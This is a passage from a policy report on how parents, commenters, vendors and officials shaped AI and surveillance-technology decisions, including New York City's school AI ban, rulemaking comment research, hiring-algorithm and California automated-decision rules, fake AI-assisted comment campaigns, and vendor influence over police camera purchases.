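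Organized opposition fits the sequence better. The city went from almost no restrictions in March to possible limits for the youngest children in May and a ban through eighth grade in September. Over the same period, the petition passed 3,000 signatures and half the council joined the opposition. When the city announced the ban, Council Member Rita Joseph told parents, "You signed petitions. You filled our inboxes. Government listened" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). Politicians have an incentive to credit constituents, but Hidalgo (2026), writing for the civic technology group BetaNYC in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, also concluded that parent organizing had forced the policy.

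The long meeting in April probably made the opposition more visible but wasn't essential to it. If nobody had testified that night, the high school would still have been gone, and Samuels would still have had thousands of written comments, the petition, and a letter from a majority of the council. The result would likely have been the same ban or something close to it. Without the campaign as a whole, the March draft would probably have survived with small changes.

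The panel's power over contracts helped stop the high school and several products, but the panel did not decide the ban on students' use of AI. Mamdani and Samuels did, so opponents had to persuade two people instead of 13. That made a quick change possible, but the two could reverse it just as quickly. MORE-UFT, a caucus of teachers within the coalition, objected to mayoral control itself and complained that Mamdani had not met with the coalition.

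Some of the change might also have happened without New York's parents. Los Angeles announced its own moratorium on the same day, and the president of the country's second-largest teachers union had called in late May for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools. Officials can also restrict AI on their own initiative. Both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, well before the New York coalition existed, and were reconsidering within months (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). In 2026, by contrast, New York officials first proposed a permissive policy and then abandoned it under criticism.

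### Who was heard less?

People who wanted students to use AI with guidance had trouble making themselves heard, and their position was easily counted as support for one side. Julia Nasef, a student member of the panel, said in April that many of her peers found AI helpful when they used it "intentionally," such as to understand math and science. She asked for clear, student-centered guidelines. She also said many people felt AI taught that results matter more than learning. The advocates' account of the meeting simply listed both student members among those who spoke against the expansion of AI.

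The comments on the guidance had a similar gap. Educators wrote 48% of the roughly 6,000 comments and parents wrote 42%, so students and everyone else wrote at most about 600. New York has roughly 900,000 students, so the parents who commented, perhaps 2,500 of them, numbered fewer than three for every 1,000 students. The published breakdown doesn't include what commenters wanted, so we can't tell from it whether the educators agreed with the parents.

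Families who wanted the AI high school mostly showed their interest by applying. Samuels said the school had received a significant number of applications, while Faulkner heard from almost no supporters. Lisa Marks, a Manhattan parent who would have considered the school for her child, told the Daily News that having the option would have been good for the city. Supporters are similarly underrepresented at hearings on new housing.

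Principals also faced problems that got less attention. Many schools renew the same software each year with a new purchase order, so the July pause could hold up programs they had used for years. One Manhattan principal said the school had already set budgets and planned help for struggling students around those tools.

New York's planned Technology in Schools Coalition could correct some of this. Its members are to include students, educators, parent leaders, elected officials, advocates, union representatives and experts. They will study the moratorium and the high school pilots during the school year, then publish recommendations. The head of Tech:NYC, a technology industry group, says she will serve on it.

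The city's last such group, which an earlier chancellor appointed in June 2025 to work on AI, is not encouraging. Haimson, who was a member, says the department refused to give the group a list of the AI products in schools, citing nondisclosure agreements with vendors, and did not let members comment on the March guidance before its release. A separate advisory council that included industry leaders did help develop the guidance.

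The new coalition will also have to judge the ban without a good baseline, because city officials admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using. If test scores change this year, nobody will know how much AI the students gave up. The coalition could still compare the high school classes in the pilots with similar classes outside them, but only if someone chooses those classes carefully.

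### What other districts did

| District | Who decided | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York City | Mayor and chancellor, with no board vote | One-year ban for students through eighth grade |
| Los Angeles | Administrators, with no board vote | One-year ban for all students on district devices |
| Portland, Oregon | School board, in its budget vote | Pause on generative AI, and a board vote on every such contract |
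| Haverford, Pennsylvania | School board, in a contract vote | Bought two AI tools |
| Sarasota County, Florida | School board, in a policy vote | Adopted an AI policy while students objected |
| Chicago | No decision on a moratorium | AI filter in place as of December 3, 2026 |

Los Angeles administrators imposed the wider ban, which covered about 378,000 students, without asking the school board. Board member Nick Melvoin thought the public should hear about the policy but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board," according to Education Week (2026). Parents who had come to a committee meeting to demand a moratorium learned that one was already in place, and some edited their speeches on the spot to say thank you.

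That night's testimony did not steer the decision, but earlier pressure may have. The board had restricted students' screen time that summer, and the same parents' group had been campaigning for tighter limits. Administrators could have acted to avoid another fight, or because they thought a ban was right. The minutes record grateful parents and no board vote, so a researcher who read only the minutes could miss the earlier pressure.

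In Chicago, opponents worked through an election. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reported in September that candidates for the city's first fully elected school board were signing a pledge about AI in schools. Twelve of the board's 21 members have signed it. By December 3, the district had a filter but no moratorium. Newly elected members take office in January 2027, so this majority has not yet had to vote. Seattle's schools adopted partial limits after a rally in November. The timing is consistent with the rally having influenced the district, but districts often have a policy in preparation before anyone rallies about it.

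Sarasota's school board adopted its AI policy in November despite students' warnings about the harms of AI. Board members called the guidelines a work in progress and said the policy brought the district into line with state rules (Sheridan, 2026, *Sarasota students warn of harms of AI in schools*). Those rules gave the board a reason to adopt a policy that night regardless of the students' testimony.

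The school board in Haverford, near Philadelphia, approved contracts for SchoolAI and Brisk, two tools for students and teachers. Parents were pushing back against the vote in late June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Haverford parents are worried about chatbots in classrooms* (2026). Once a board has signed, parents have to persuade members to reverse their decision, which is much harder than persuading them to wait.

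The school district in Broward County, Florida, had already used a $1.2 million donation to buy MagicSchool AI, which helps teachers plan lessons and write to parents, when its board took up objections to the tool. On June 23, 2026, board member Adam Cervera proposed a pause until the district had completed a written review and the board had approved safeguards, according to WFLA Orlando's *Broward School Board Considers Pausing AI-powered Educational Program* (2026). Residents supported the pause in written comments posted by Broward County Public Schools (2026).

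The proposal did not end the district's plans for AI. On August 19, eight weeks later, staff presented a districtwide AI program for students, teachers and families, according to slides by Cone, Correll and colleagues (2026), in *Broward Powered by AI*. This does not establish whether the board delayed MagicSchool itself. In September, Florida's Board of Education settled part of the argument statewide by requiring parents to opt in before students interact directly with AI teaching tools, according to Saunders (2026), in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*. Under the rule, Broward parents can refuse to let their own children use these tools directly, but they cannot stop teachers from using them.

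### Voting on contracts and only listening

A required vote can help opponents of a school product, as it does opponents of a data center, but a vote can also go against them. New York's panel voted down several AI products, while Haverford's board voted to approve a purchase.

School board contract votes, like those in city government, often don't cover cheap purchases, free tools or AI features that come with other software. Portland's board tried to close part of that gap in June 2026. Until it adopts an AI policy, it must authorize every contract related to generative AI, even those below its usual $150,000 threshold, according to Willamette Week (2026). The board added the rule as an amendment to the budget, which it had to pass anyway. The rule would not cover free accounts.

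Boards that only listen can still matter if the officials with power pay attention. The New York panel had no vote on the guidance in April, yet the chancellor later spoke of the anger he had heard from families. The panel's meeting served as a protest on the record. The two largest bans came from officials who did not need a board's approval, which counts against the view that public influence depends on required votes. But those officials were also free to ignore the public, and parents in a district with a less receptive chancellor would have had no recourse except the next contract.

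In both kinds of district, the gains can be temporary. New York's ban covers one school year, and Mamdani has said the city may extend or amend it. On October 28, mayoral appointees on the panel supplied the votes to extend a contract with PowerSchool, whose student records system had suffered an enormous data breach, according to Haimson (2026) in *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again*. Mamdani had picked a new slate of members since the panel voted against Age of Learning in April, and a panel's refusals don't bind later members.

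### Are the restrictions good for learning?

Parents may have influenced these policies whether or not the policies help children. Supporters of the restrictions argue that schools should not try unproven products on children. Emily Cherkin of the University of Washington made that argument to Fortune (2026), calling school AI untested. Mamdani said he had not yet seen a study without industry sponsorship that showed benefits in elementary and middle school. Shael Polakow-Suransky, a former deputy chancellor, described a Bronx class using an AI math tutor to convert fractions to decimals. Many students eventually got the right answers, but few showed that they understood the concept, and the teacher was too busy fixing technical problems to spend much time with any of them. Some research links writing essays with AI to weaker critical thinking. If young children need to struggle with a problem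 to learn from it, a year's delay does them little harm.

Opponents of the restrictions can point to studies in which personalized AI tutors improved learning, and a ban denies those gains to students who can't afford a tutor at home. Dan Weisberg, another former deputy chancellor, argued that AI can help teachers find students who are far behind and design lessons to help them catch up. New York still allows teachers to plan with AI, so the ban leaves much of that benefit in place. According to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), early exposure for everyone would prevent a skills gap, because children need to become "AI creators, not just consumers." That argument is stronger for teenagers than for six-year-olds, and Tech:NYC's head asked the city to allow high school students more than an hour a week. Students will also keep using chatbots at home, where no teacher can show them how to check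 an answer.

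## Do written comments change government rules on AI?

Written comments do change government rules, but mostly in the details and when they come from organizations with expert staff. New York City's rules on hiring software and California's rules on automated decisions both changed considerably between the first draft and the final version. California's changes mostly gave businesses what they had asked for, though the governor wanted the same changes. Federal officials invited comments on a national AI plan in 2025, but the plan does not include the public's most common request.

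### From the inbox to the final rule

Suppose Alder Creek's state agency receives 3,000 comments on its proposed rule for AI video analysis. Staff set aside the duplicates, sort the rest by the part of the rule they address, and summarize and respond to each issue. Senior officials then decide whether to change the text. At the federal level, the White House budget office also reviews the most important rules before they become final. Anyone harmed by the final rule can sue.

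The possibility of a lawsuit gives a written comment more force than a speech. If the Alder Creek council ignores an engineer who says the software mistakes umbrellas for rifles, she can do little except speak again at another meeting. If an agency ignores the same evidence in a written comment, a court may throw out the rule. But the agency only has to answer her. Yackee (2018) writes in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* that the public has a right to participate in rulemaking "but not the right to influence" it.

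She also has to be precise. Levin describes two federal appeals courts that disagreed about the same comment letter. The Treasury Department had proposed a rule on tax deductions for landowners who permanently give up the right to develop their land, and a conservation group warned that one provision might discourage donors. One court found the department's reply too cursory. The other decided the letter was too general to need a reply, because it left officials to guess how the provision would discourage donors.

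Federal law lets agencies skip the comment period when they have good cause, such as a public health emergency, according to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In *Access Denied*, Minovi (2025) found that six science agencies issued 182 of roughly 600 final rules without a comment period in the first half of 2025. Minovi's organization, the Union of Concerned Scientists, opposes the administration's policies, and some of the 182 may have had good legal grounds. Agencies may ask for comments afterward, but by then officials have committed themselves to the text and are less likely to change it.

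### Whose comments matter most?

Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business comments had an important influence on final rules and that other comments did not. This influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. In a separate study of 40 rules from four agencies, Yackee had people code what commenters wanted and how each rule changed. Rules tended to move in the direction the comments favored, and specific recommendations from interest groups often appeared in the final text.

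*Inequality in Administrative Democracy* covers more than 260,000 comments on the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Wealthier organizations were more likely to comment and had more success in changing what agencies wrote. The study identified over 6,000 organizations, so a few famous banks probably don't explain the pattern. But finance is unusually technical, so expensive lawyers may help more there than in other subjects.

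Like research on council testimony, these studies compare requests with results, so they can't show whether an agency would have made the same change without the comment. White House reviewers can also change a rule late in the process. Research cited in Yackee's review found that they changed the final text of contentious rules from 2005 to 2011 by an average of 18%. A researcher who compares only the first draft with the final rule could credit commenters with changes that the White House demanded. Yackee also doesn't think the evidence shows that businesses control the agencies, which is known as capture. In 36 transportation rules, businesses influenced some results without dominating, perhaps because state and local governments commented too.

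Fan and Yao (2026) are more skeptical of comments in general. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, they broke 29 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules into 12,243 requirements, such as deadlines and pollution limits. They used AI to match comments to requirements, then checked what happened to each requirement. Agency staff revised 69.0% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others.

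That gap shrinks when requirements are compared only with others in the same rule. The odds of revision were still about 1.5 times as high for the heavily discussed requirements, but the plausible range ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so there may have been no effect. Commenters may write most about the rules that the EPA would have revised heavily anyway.

Only 168 requirements had five or more commenters, and they account for about 116 revisions, compared with about 6,200 for the rest. Most revisions therefore had some cause other than heavy commenting, such as the agency reconsidering on its own. Requirements with at least one opponent changed about as often as those with at least one supporter (62.3% and 68.3%), which does not fit the idea that agencies count comments as votes. But counting revisions is a crude measure. A revision could be a new comma or a much weaker limit, and the software Fan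 and Yao used to separate minor edits from substantive ones worked poorly.

### Form letters and expert letters

Advocacy groups often ask supporters to send an agency the same letter. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) describes a study of 720 such campaigns and 417 comments from companies and organizations, all about EPA rules proposed between 2012 and 2016. The average campaign brought in 10,487 submissions, but half brought in 408 or fewer. The researchers checked whether each request matched what the EPA did on five points, such as who had to comply and by when.

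| | Mass campaigns | Comments from companies and organizations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The EPA acknowledged the comment | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references in the EPA's responses | 3 | 14 |
| Requests consistent with the change in the rule | 26% | 42% |

The EPA therefore noticed the campaigns about as often as the expert letters but discussed them much less. The gap in results is harder to interpret because most campaigns by advocates of regulation asked for stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter requirements or later deadlines. An agency can easily extend a deadline by six months, but a much stricter limit may require new evidence and a new legal argument, so the campaigns might have done poorly even if each had included a 16-page technical report.

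The number of comments can still have some effect. According to Judge-Lord, agencies are much more likely to address concerns about who bears the burden of a policy when commenters raise them, and more likely still when more people do. To address a concern, though, an agency may do no more than add a paragraph of explanation. Research by Maraam Dwidar, summarized by the Niskanen Center, suggests that comments from coalitions of different kinds of organizations also have more influence.

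A survey of 115 former EPA regulators found that they valued comments that offered data and technical recommendations. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important federal rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer language, and significantly less often when it asked for a different policy. Legal objections got the longest replies but rarely changed the policy.

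Legal objections can still be useful despite that last result. An agency can't easily accept the argument that it has no authority to issue a rule, because it would have to give up the rule, but the objection goes on the record and the commenter can use it later in court. In Alder Creek's state, the comment most likely to change the text would be something like a request to count every mistaken police dispatch as a false alarm, with a sentence the agency could paste in and records showing why the change matters.

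A long agency reply to comments is also weak evidence that they changed a rule. Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, as described by Fan and Yao, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to show a future judge that they considered it.

### Who brings evidence to AI policy?

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied responses to 40 federal requests for comment about AI to test part of the idea that technology companies might overwhelm regulators with research nobody else can match. They started with 13,698 comments, removed form letters and anything under two pages, and used AI to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

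Businesses included fewer citations in their comments than most other organizations. In comments of equal length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as individual companies, which suggests that companies may leave the formal arguments to the associations that represent them.

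But a citation is only one kind of evidence. If a vendor tells an agency that an audit would cost it $400,000, there may be no published article to cite, yet the figure could influence the rule more than 50 academic papers would. The study measured what commenters supplied and did not check whether agencies used it. It also left out what companies tell officials in private meetings. That matters because Yackee's work on transportation rules suggests that lobbying before an agency publishes a draft can influence the draft's contents or prevent its publication.

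### New York City's hiring-algorithm rules

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to regulate software that scores or ranks job candidates. Employers who use such a tool must get an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The law applies when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, and the Council left the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to work out what that means.

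The department published a first draft in September 2022 and drew so many comments that it postponed enforcement. It published a second draft in December, held another hearing in January 2023, and adopted the final rules in April. Enforcement began that July, six months after the law took effect.

| Issue | Earlier draft | Final rule | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When a score counts as substantial help | Includes using it to "modify" a human conclusion | Only if it is the sole factor, outweighs every other one, or overrules the human conclusion | Narrower, as employers wanted |
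| What counts as machine learning | Only models refined with test data or a similar method | No such condition | Broader, as civil rights groups wanted |
| How auditors compare scores | Average score of each group | Share of each group that scores above the median | Technical correction |
| Who may audit | Anyone not involved in using or developing the tool | Also no job or financial interest at the employer or vendor | Stricter |

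The change in how auditors compare scores shows that a technical comment can affect what an audit finds. Suppose a tool scores ten men and ten women. Five men get 50 and five get 70. Eight women get 55 and two get 80. Both groups average 60, so comparing averages shows no difference. But the median of all 20 scores is 55, and half the men score above it compared with a fifth of the women. The final rule compares these two rates, so an employer would have to publish that the women's rate is 40% of the men's.

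Comments probably steered several of these details. The department made the changes soon after receiving the comments, and it explained many of them in its notices as responses. Staff probably would not have rewritten the arithmetic on their own within three months. The narrow definition of substantial help probably mattered most, though, because it lets employers decide that the law doesn't cover their tool if a manager considers other factors. Researchers from Cornell University and other institutions checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but nobody outside the companies could tell.

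The first draft already had most of that narrow definition, so comments can't explain all of it. Dropping "modify" helped employers a little more. Civil rights groups got a broader definition of machine learning, but it does little for a candidate whose employer says a person made the final decision.

### California's rules on automated decisions

In November 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, opened a formal comment period on draft rules that would have let people opt out of some automated decisions and required companies to explain how those decisions work. The draft covered software that replaced or "substantially" facilitated human decisions, some advertising based on people's behavior, and the use of personal data to train certain systems.

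Business groups argued that the draft was too expensive and exceeded the agency's authority. Privacy groups and labor unions wanted the broad version. After the comment period, the agency removed behavioral advertising and training from these provisions and limited them to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. It also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence. The agency estimated that the changes cut first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply, CalMatters reported in May 2025.

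Suppose an employer's software ranks applicants, and a manager reads the ranking and the applications before choosing. The first draft might have covered the software because its ranking was an important factor in the decision. The final rules probably don't cover it if the manager understands the ranking and has the authority to reject it. Applicants would then have no right under these provisions to learn how the ranking worked.

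The agency held a second comment period on the narrower text. Privacy groups and unions objected again, but the board unanimously adopted the rules in July 2025 without restoring what it had cut. The state approved them that September, and the main duties for automated decisions begin in January 2027.

The final rules are closer to what businesses asked for than New York's are, but the cause is less clear. In April 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency urging it to narrow the rules. A group of state legislators had already questioned its authority, and at least one member of its board had called the draft too broad. These officials would probably have forced some of the same cuts even if businesses had sent no comments. The comments may have mattered more for supplying cost estimates and alternative wording. The legal duty to respond to comments didn't protect the privacy groups,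 since the agency could explain its choice and go ahead.

### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In early 2025, the White House asked the public what its national AI plan should say. The White House (2025) published the more than 10,000 responses in April, and the plan followed in July. Because the plan was advice without the force of law, officials did not have to answer the comments.

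Individuals sent 9,313 of the 10,068 submissions, or about 93%, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) by IFP, a science and technology policy think tank. About 95% of these individuals' comments were about AI and copyright, and many expressed concern for artists. Over 90% were very short and negative, with no detailed proposal. IFP identified 721 submissions from organizations as most likely to contain substantive ideas and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them.

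*AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the 755 submissions from organizations with the final plan. The last column below covers whether the administration was already heading in that direction.

| Common request | In the plan? | Did the administration already want it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI education and job training | Yes | Yes, in earlier executive orders |
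| More energy and data centers | Yes, going beyond what commenters suggested | Yes |
| Partnerships and federal technical standards | Yes, with politically contentious topics removed from the standards | Partly |
| Guidance on copyright | No | No, the president warned that strict enforcement could slow innovation |
| A national privacy law | No | There was little sign of it |
| Limits on high-risk uses | No | No, it wanted fewer barriers |

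The plan mostly contains requests that the administration already favored, so the matches are weak evidence of influence. Popular requests that would have changed the administration's direction are a better test, and the plan included none of the three. It didn't mention the individuals' main request. It did prioritize fighting "woke AI", which few organizations had brought up, and told agencies to consider limiting some AI funding for states whose AI rules might hinder it.

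Some of the omissions have reasonable explanations. Courts were already deciding copyright cases, and a privacy law would need Congress. A comparison by topic can also miss influence over smaller matters, such as which office should run a program. Still, 9,313 individuals commented, and the volume of comments on copyright did not get it into the plan.

Other governments have handled AI consultations differently, according to *Lost in Translation (2025)*. Colombia released its final AI roadmap six days after its consultation closed. The draft's structure and content were intact, yet officials said citizens' feedback had "improved" it. Australia's government matched public concerns to actions and set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards, which many commenters had wanted. A US report on the risks of openly available AI models mentioned the consultation but did not show how comments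 had influenced the result.

### Feedback on the government's own AI

Notice and comment doesn't cover the AI tools that agencies buy or build for themselves. The main requirement to consult the public about these tools comes from M-25-21, a memo the White House budget office sent to agencies in April 2025. The requirement applies to "high-impact" AI, such as a system whose output is the main basis for a decision about someone's benefits or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their effects, keep people in charge of them, and seek feedback from users and the public. They had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

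This duty is much weaker than the one for rules. The memo lets agencies choose how to collect feedback, so a survey of people who have just used a website may be enough. Agencies do not have to respond in writing, and the memo gives the public no right to sue. An agency could record a disabled veteran's objection to software that helps decide her claim, then keep using the software without explaining why.

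There is little evidence on whether agencies comply. Under an earlier memo with a similar consultation duty, agencies reported 227 AI uses at the end of 2024 that could affect people's rights or safety, and received extra time to meet the requirements for 206 of them. Those figures show that agencies started slowly, but they don't cover what agencies did by the new deadline in April 2026. Agencies publish lists of their AI uses, but they write the entries themselves, and an entry that mentions feedback doesn't show that the feedback changed anything. A better check would be to find systems that agencies altered or dropped after hearing from the public.

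### Fake comments and AI-written ones

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. About 8.5 million of those came from a campaign funded by broadband companies. The campaign had hired firms to sign up real people, but most of the firms faked people's consent. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew. A 19-year-old college student who supported net neutrality used software to submit another 7.7 million comments under made-up names.

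The fakes probably didn't decide the outcome. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, removed the form letters and duplicates and found that 99.7% of the remaining 800,000 or so comments opposed repeal. The commission repealed the rules anyway, by 3 votes to 2. Its majority had made up its mind about the policy, and the law didn't require it to follow the majority of comments. The fakes harmed the people whose names appeared on opinions they didn't hold, and weakened everyone else's confidence that officials could find the genuine comments.

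A more recent case in Southern California may have had a larger effect. In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality for more than 17 million people voted 7 to 5 against a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. The board had received an unusually high number of comments against the proposal, more than 20,000. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, reported that they came through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign, and environmental groups have called for an investigation into whether people had really sent the messages.

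The use of CiviClick doesn't prove fraud, because a message that software helped write may still express a real person's opinion. The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. A tie would ordinarily have defeated the proposal, so at least two of the seven opponents would have had to switch sides for it to pass. They had also heard from industry, and may have worried about costs on their own. But most of the board's members are elected local officials, who have more reason than career staff to care about 20,000 angry emails. Large numbers of fake comments are therefore likely to be more effective with such a board than with a federal agency that has to answer arguments.

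AI also removes one of the agencies' main defenses against mass comment campaigns. Staff can easily spot 20,000 identical letters and treat them as one. If software writes 20,000 different letters, each with its own anecdote, staff have to read them or find another way to tell that they came from one campaign. AI could also flood an agency with technical objections, and staff would have to check which were significant. Levin notes an older version of this worry, that well-funded groups can bombard an agency with comments for strategic advantage.

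The same tools could help people who have no lawyer. An Alder Creek resident might know that the gun-detection software once sent officers to her son's school by mistake, but not which section of a 90-page proposal deals with false alarms. A chatbot could find the section and help her suggest new wording. Fan and Yao think the main inequality is in people's ability to identify and contest particular requirements, which such a tool would improve. It would help residents like her least if companies used it to produce a hundred times as many comments.

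### Can AI sort the comments?

Agencies have been interested in automated sorting for years. In 2021, the federal Chief Data Officers Council reported on a pilot that used language software to group comments by topic. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement (2026)* proposes going further by having software map the issues commenters raise, help document how the agency answered each one, and flag near-duplicates generated by a single organization. Agencies would count form letters as a sign of public concern but not as independent technical evidence, and would disclose how much weight they gave each kind of comment. For a rule with 700,000 comments, some automated sorting seems unavoidable.

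Software may overlook the one comment that matters. In *Ohio v. EPA*, according to the dissenters, a single comment was enough to halt a pollution plan. Suppose a proposed rule draws 20 significant objections and a tool has a 90% chance of finding each one. If its misses are independent, its chance of finding all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Tired human readers miss things too, so the tool should be compared with them. It is probably safest to have people check what the software sets aside.

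When Tran and colleagues tested their AI model against human readers, it found about 90% of the sentences in comments that cited evidence, but about 18% of the sentences it picked out were wrong. Finding a citation is easier than recognizing a new legal objection in a badly written comment. If an agency published its sorted list of issues before finishing the rule, commenters could look for their own objections and report any that the software had missed.

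## How can vendors, agencies and states shape or undo local decisions?

Residents of Fresno, California, campaigned against Flock's license plate readers for almost a year, and the city decided to let the contract expire in February 2027. On December 3, 2026, the council voted unanimously to buy 88 plate readers from Axon, another police technology company, as part of a $26.6 million deal (Morano, 2026, *Fresno council says 'yes' to automated license plate readers in new deal*). The campaign ended the Flock contract but not the city's use of plate readers. Vendors, police departments and state governments can influence a local decision before the vote and work around it or overrule it afterward.

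### Persuasion and capture

A public process is captured when it comes to serve the interest it is supposed to check. A vendor does not capture a process just by arguing for its own product. If the gun-detection company's sales manager tells the Alder Creek council that the software saves lives, members know who employs him, and they can ask the engineer with the umbrella records what she thinks. Four questions help distinguish capture from advocacy.

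| Question | Ordinary persuasion in Alder Creek | A warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints? | The council picks the privacy board from open applications | The police chief picks it |
| Who pays? | The city pays, after a vote | A foundation that the vendor supports pays for the first two years |
| Who supplies the information? | The vendor presents its tests, and the board gets the raw results | The board sees only the vendor's summary |
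| Whose requests win? | The police sometimes change or drop a plan | The police win even when the board's evidence is strong |

One warning sign proves little, since a retired officer whom the chief appointed may be the board's toughest questioner. The last question is the most useful, and the disputes to check are those in which the evidence went against the police or the vendor.

### Information that comes from the seller

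Gizmodo reported in 2019 that Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, scripted or approved much of what its police partners told the public about the company. Ring said it asked to see announcements beforehand to make sure they described its products accurately. That is a fair reason, but residents would have taken the announcements for the police department's own opinion.

In 2024, Kansas lawmakers went further and approved $5 million in school grants for gun-detection software, with specifications that only one company, ZeroEyes, could meet, the Associated Press reported. Among other things, the product had to be in use in at least 30 states. That requirement measures sales more than accuracy, though one could defend it as a way to keep untested products out of schools. Governor Laura Kelly removed the specifications with a line-item veto. If they had survived, a Kansas school board could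 have held an open hearing on which software to buy with the grant, but only ZeroEyes would have qualified.

Vendors also produce much of the research that councils hear. In 2024, Flock published a study in which its own employees credited its cameras with helping to solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States. Johnny Nhan, an academic who advised on the study, later told the news site 404 Media that the police data were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics. Because Flock published the study under its own name, a careful council member could discount it, but few members have better evidence to use instead.

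Dunwoody, Georgia, is harder to classify. A resident, Jason Hunyar, got access logs through a public records request. They showed that Flock employees had opened the city's cameras, including one in a children's gymnastics room, 404 Media reported. Flock confirmed that it had used the cameras in sales demonstrations for other police departments, but objected to how residents described this and defended itself at council meetings. The council then renewed the contract with more safeguards. It knew the facts, heard both sides and bargained for changes, so although some residents may call this capture, it looks more like a council that wanted the cameras.

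### Free equipment and other people's money

Donors can pay for a tool that a council might not have funded. ProPublica reported in 2014 that the Los Angeles police foundation had bought Palantir's data software for the city's police in 2007 with $200,000 from the retailer Target. The purchase therefore bypassed the city's usual contract process.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors did vote on a larger gift in 2025, worth about $9.4 million, for a police center that monitors cameras and drones. It came through a foundation backed by Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Larsen doesn't sell the police their cameras, and has said he wants a safer city. But a vote on whether to accept free equipment doesn't show whether the city would have spent $9.4 million of its own money on it.

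A pilot can have a similar effect by making a purchase look provisional. Mountain View's police chief was still calling the city's 30 Flock cameras a "pilot program" in the February 2026 notice announcing their shutdown (Canfield, 2026, *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield*). By then they had been running for more than a year.

Vendor funding does not always determine the recipient's position, though. In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million AI training academy funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Less than a year later, the union's president called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools.

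### Do board members' ties predict their advice?

The best evidence comes from the committees of outside experts that advise the U.S. Food and Drug Administration on new drugs, because members vote in public and disclose their financial ties. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant had disclosed a conflict of interest. Excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the outcome of any vote they examined.

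Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied a longer period, 1997 to 2011, and separated kinds of financial ties. Members without a financial tie voted for the company's drug about 52% of the time, compared with 63% for members with ties only to that company and 84% for those who had served on its own advisory board. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

Suppose three of the nine members of Alder Creek's board have ties only to the gun-detection vendor. If they voted like the drug advisers, the vendor could expect about a third of an extra vote, or 3 × (0.63 − 0.52). If all three sat on the vendor's advisory board, it could expect about one extra vote, or 3 × (0.84 − 0.52). Either gain would change the outcome only if the board was closely divided. Some of the gap may not be bias, since companies tend to hire experts who already like their products.

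Who appoints the members can matter much more, because an official who replaces a whole committee can change its majority. In 2019, most members of the Environmental Protection Agency's clean air committee, all of them Trump administration appointees, advised keeping the existing annual limit on fine soot. The Biden administration dismissed them in 2021, and in 2022 a new committee unanimously advised that the same limit was too weak. New studies published in between can't explain the whole change. A panel of soot experts that the agency had disbanded in 2018 met on its own in 2019 and recommended a stricter limit, based on much the same evidence as the first committee had.

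Appointees sometimes disagree with the officials who chose them. Also in 2019, the agency's Science Advisory Board, many of whose members the same administration had chosen, criticized the scientific basis of several of its proposed rollbacks. So a board's membership predicts its advice fairly well when the appointing official picks people for their known views on the question, and much less well otherwise. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of city privacy boards.

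An agency can also weaken a board without changing its membership, by withholding documents, as New York City did with its algorithm task force, or by providing them too late, as in Berkeley. In Fresno, a working group is helping two council members revise the city's plate reader policy, but it meets in private, so residents can't see whose requests it accepts.

### Cameras that came back

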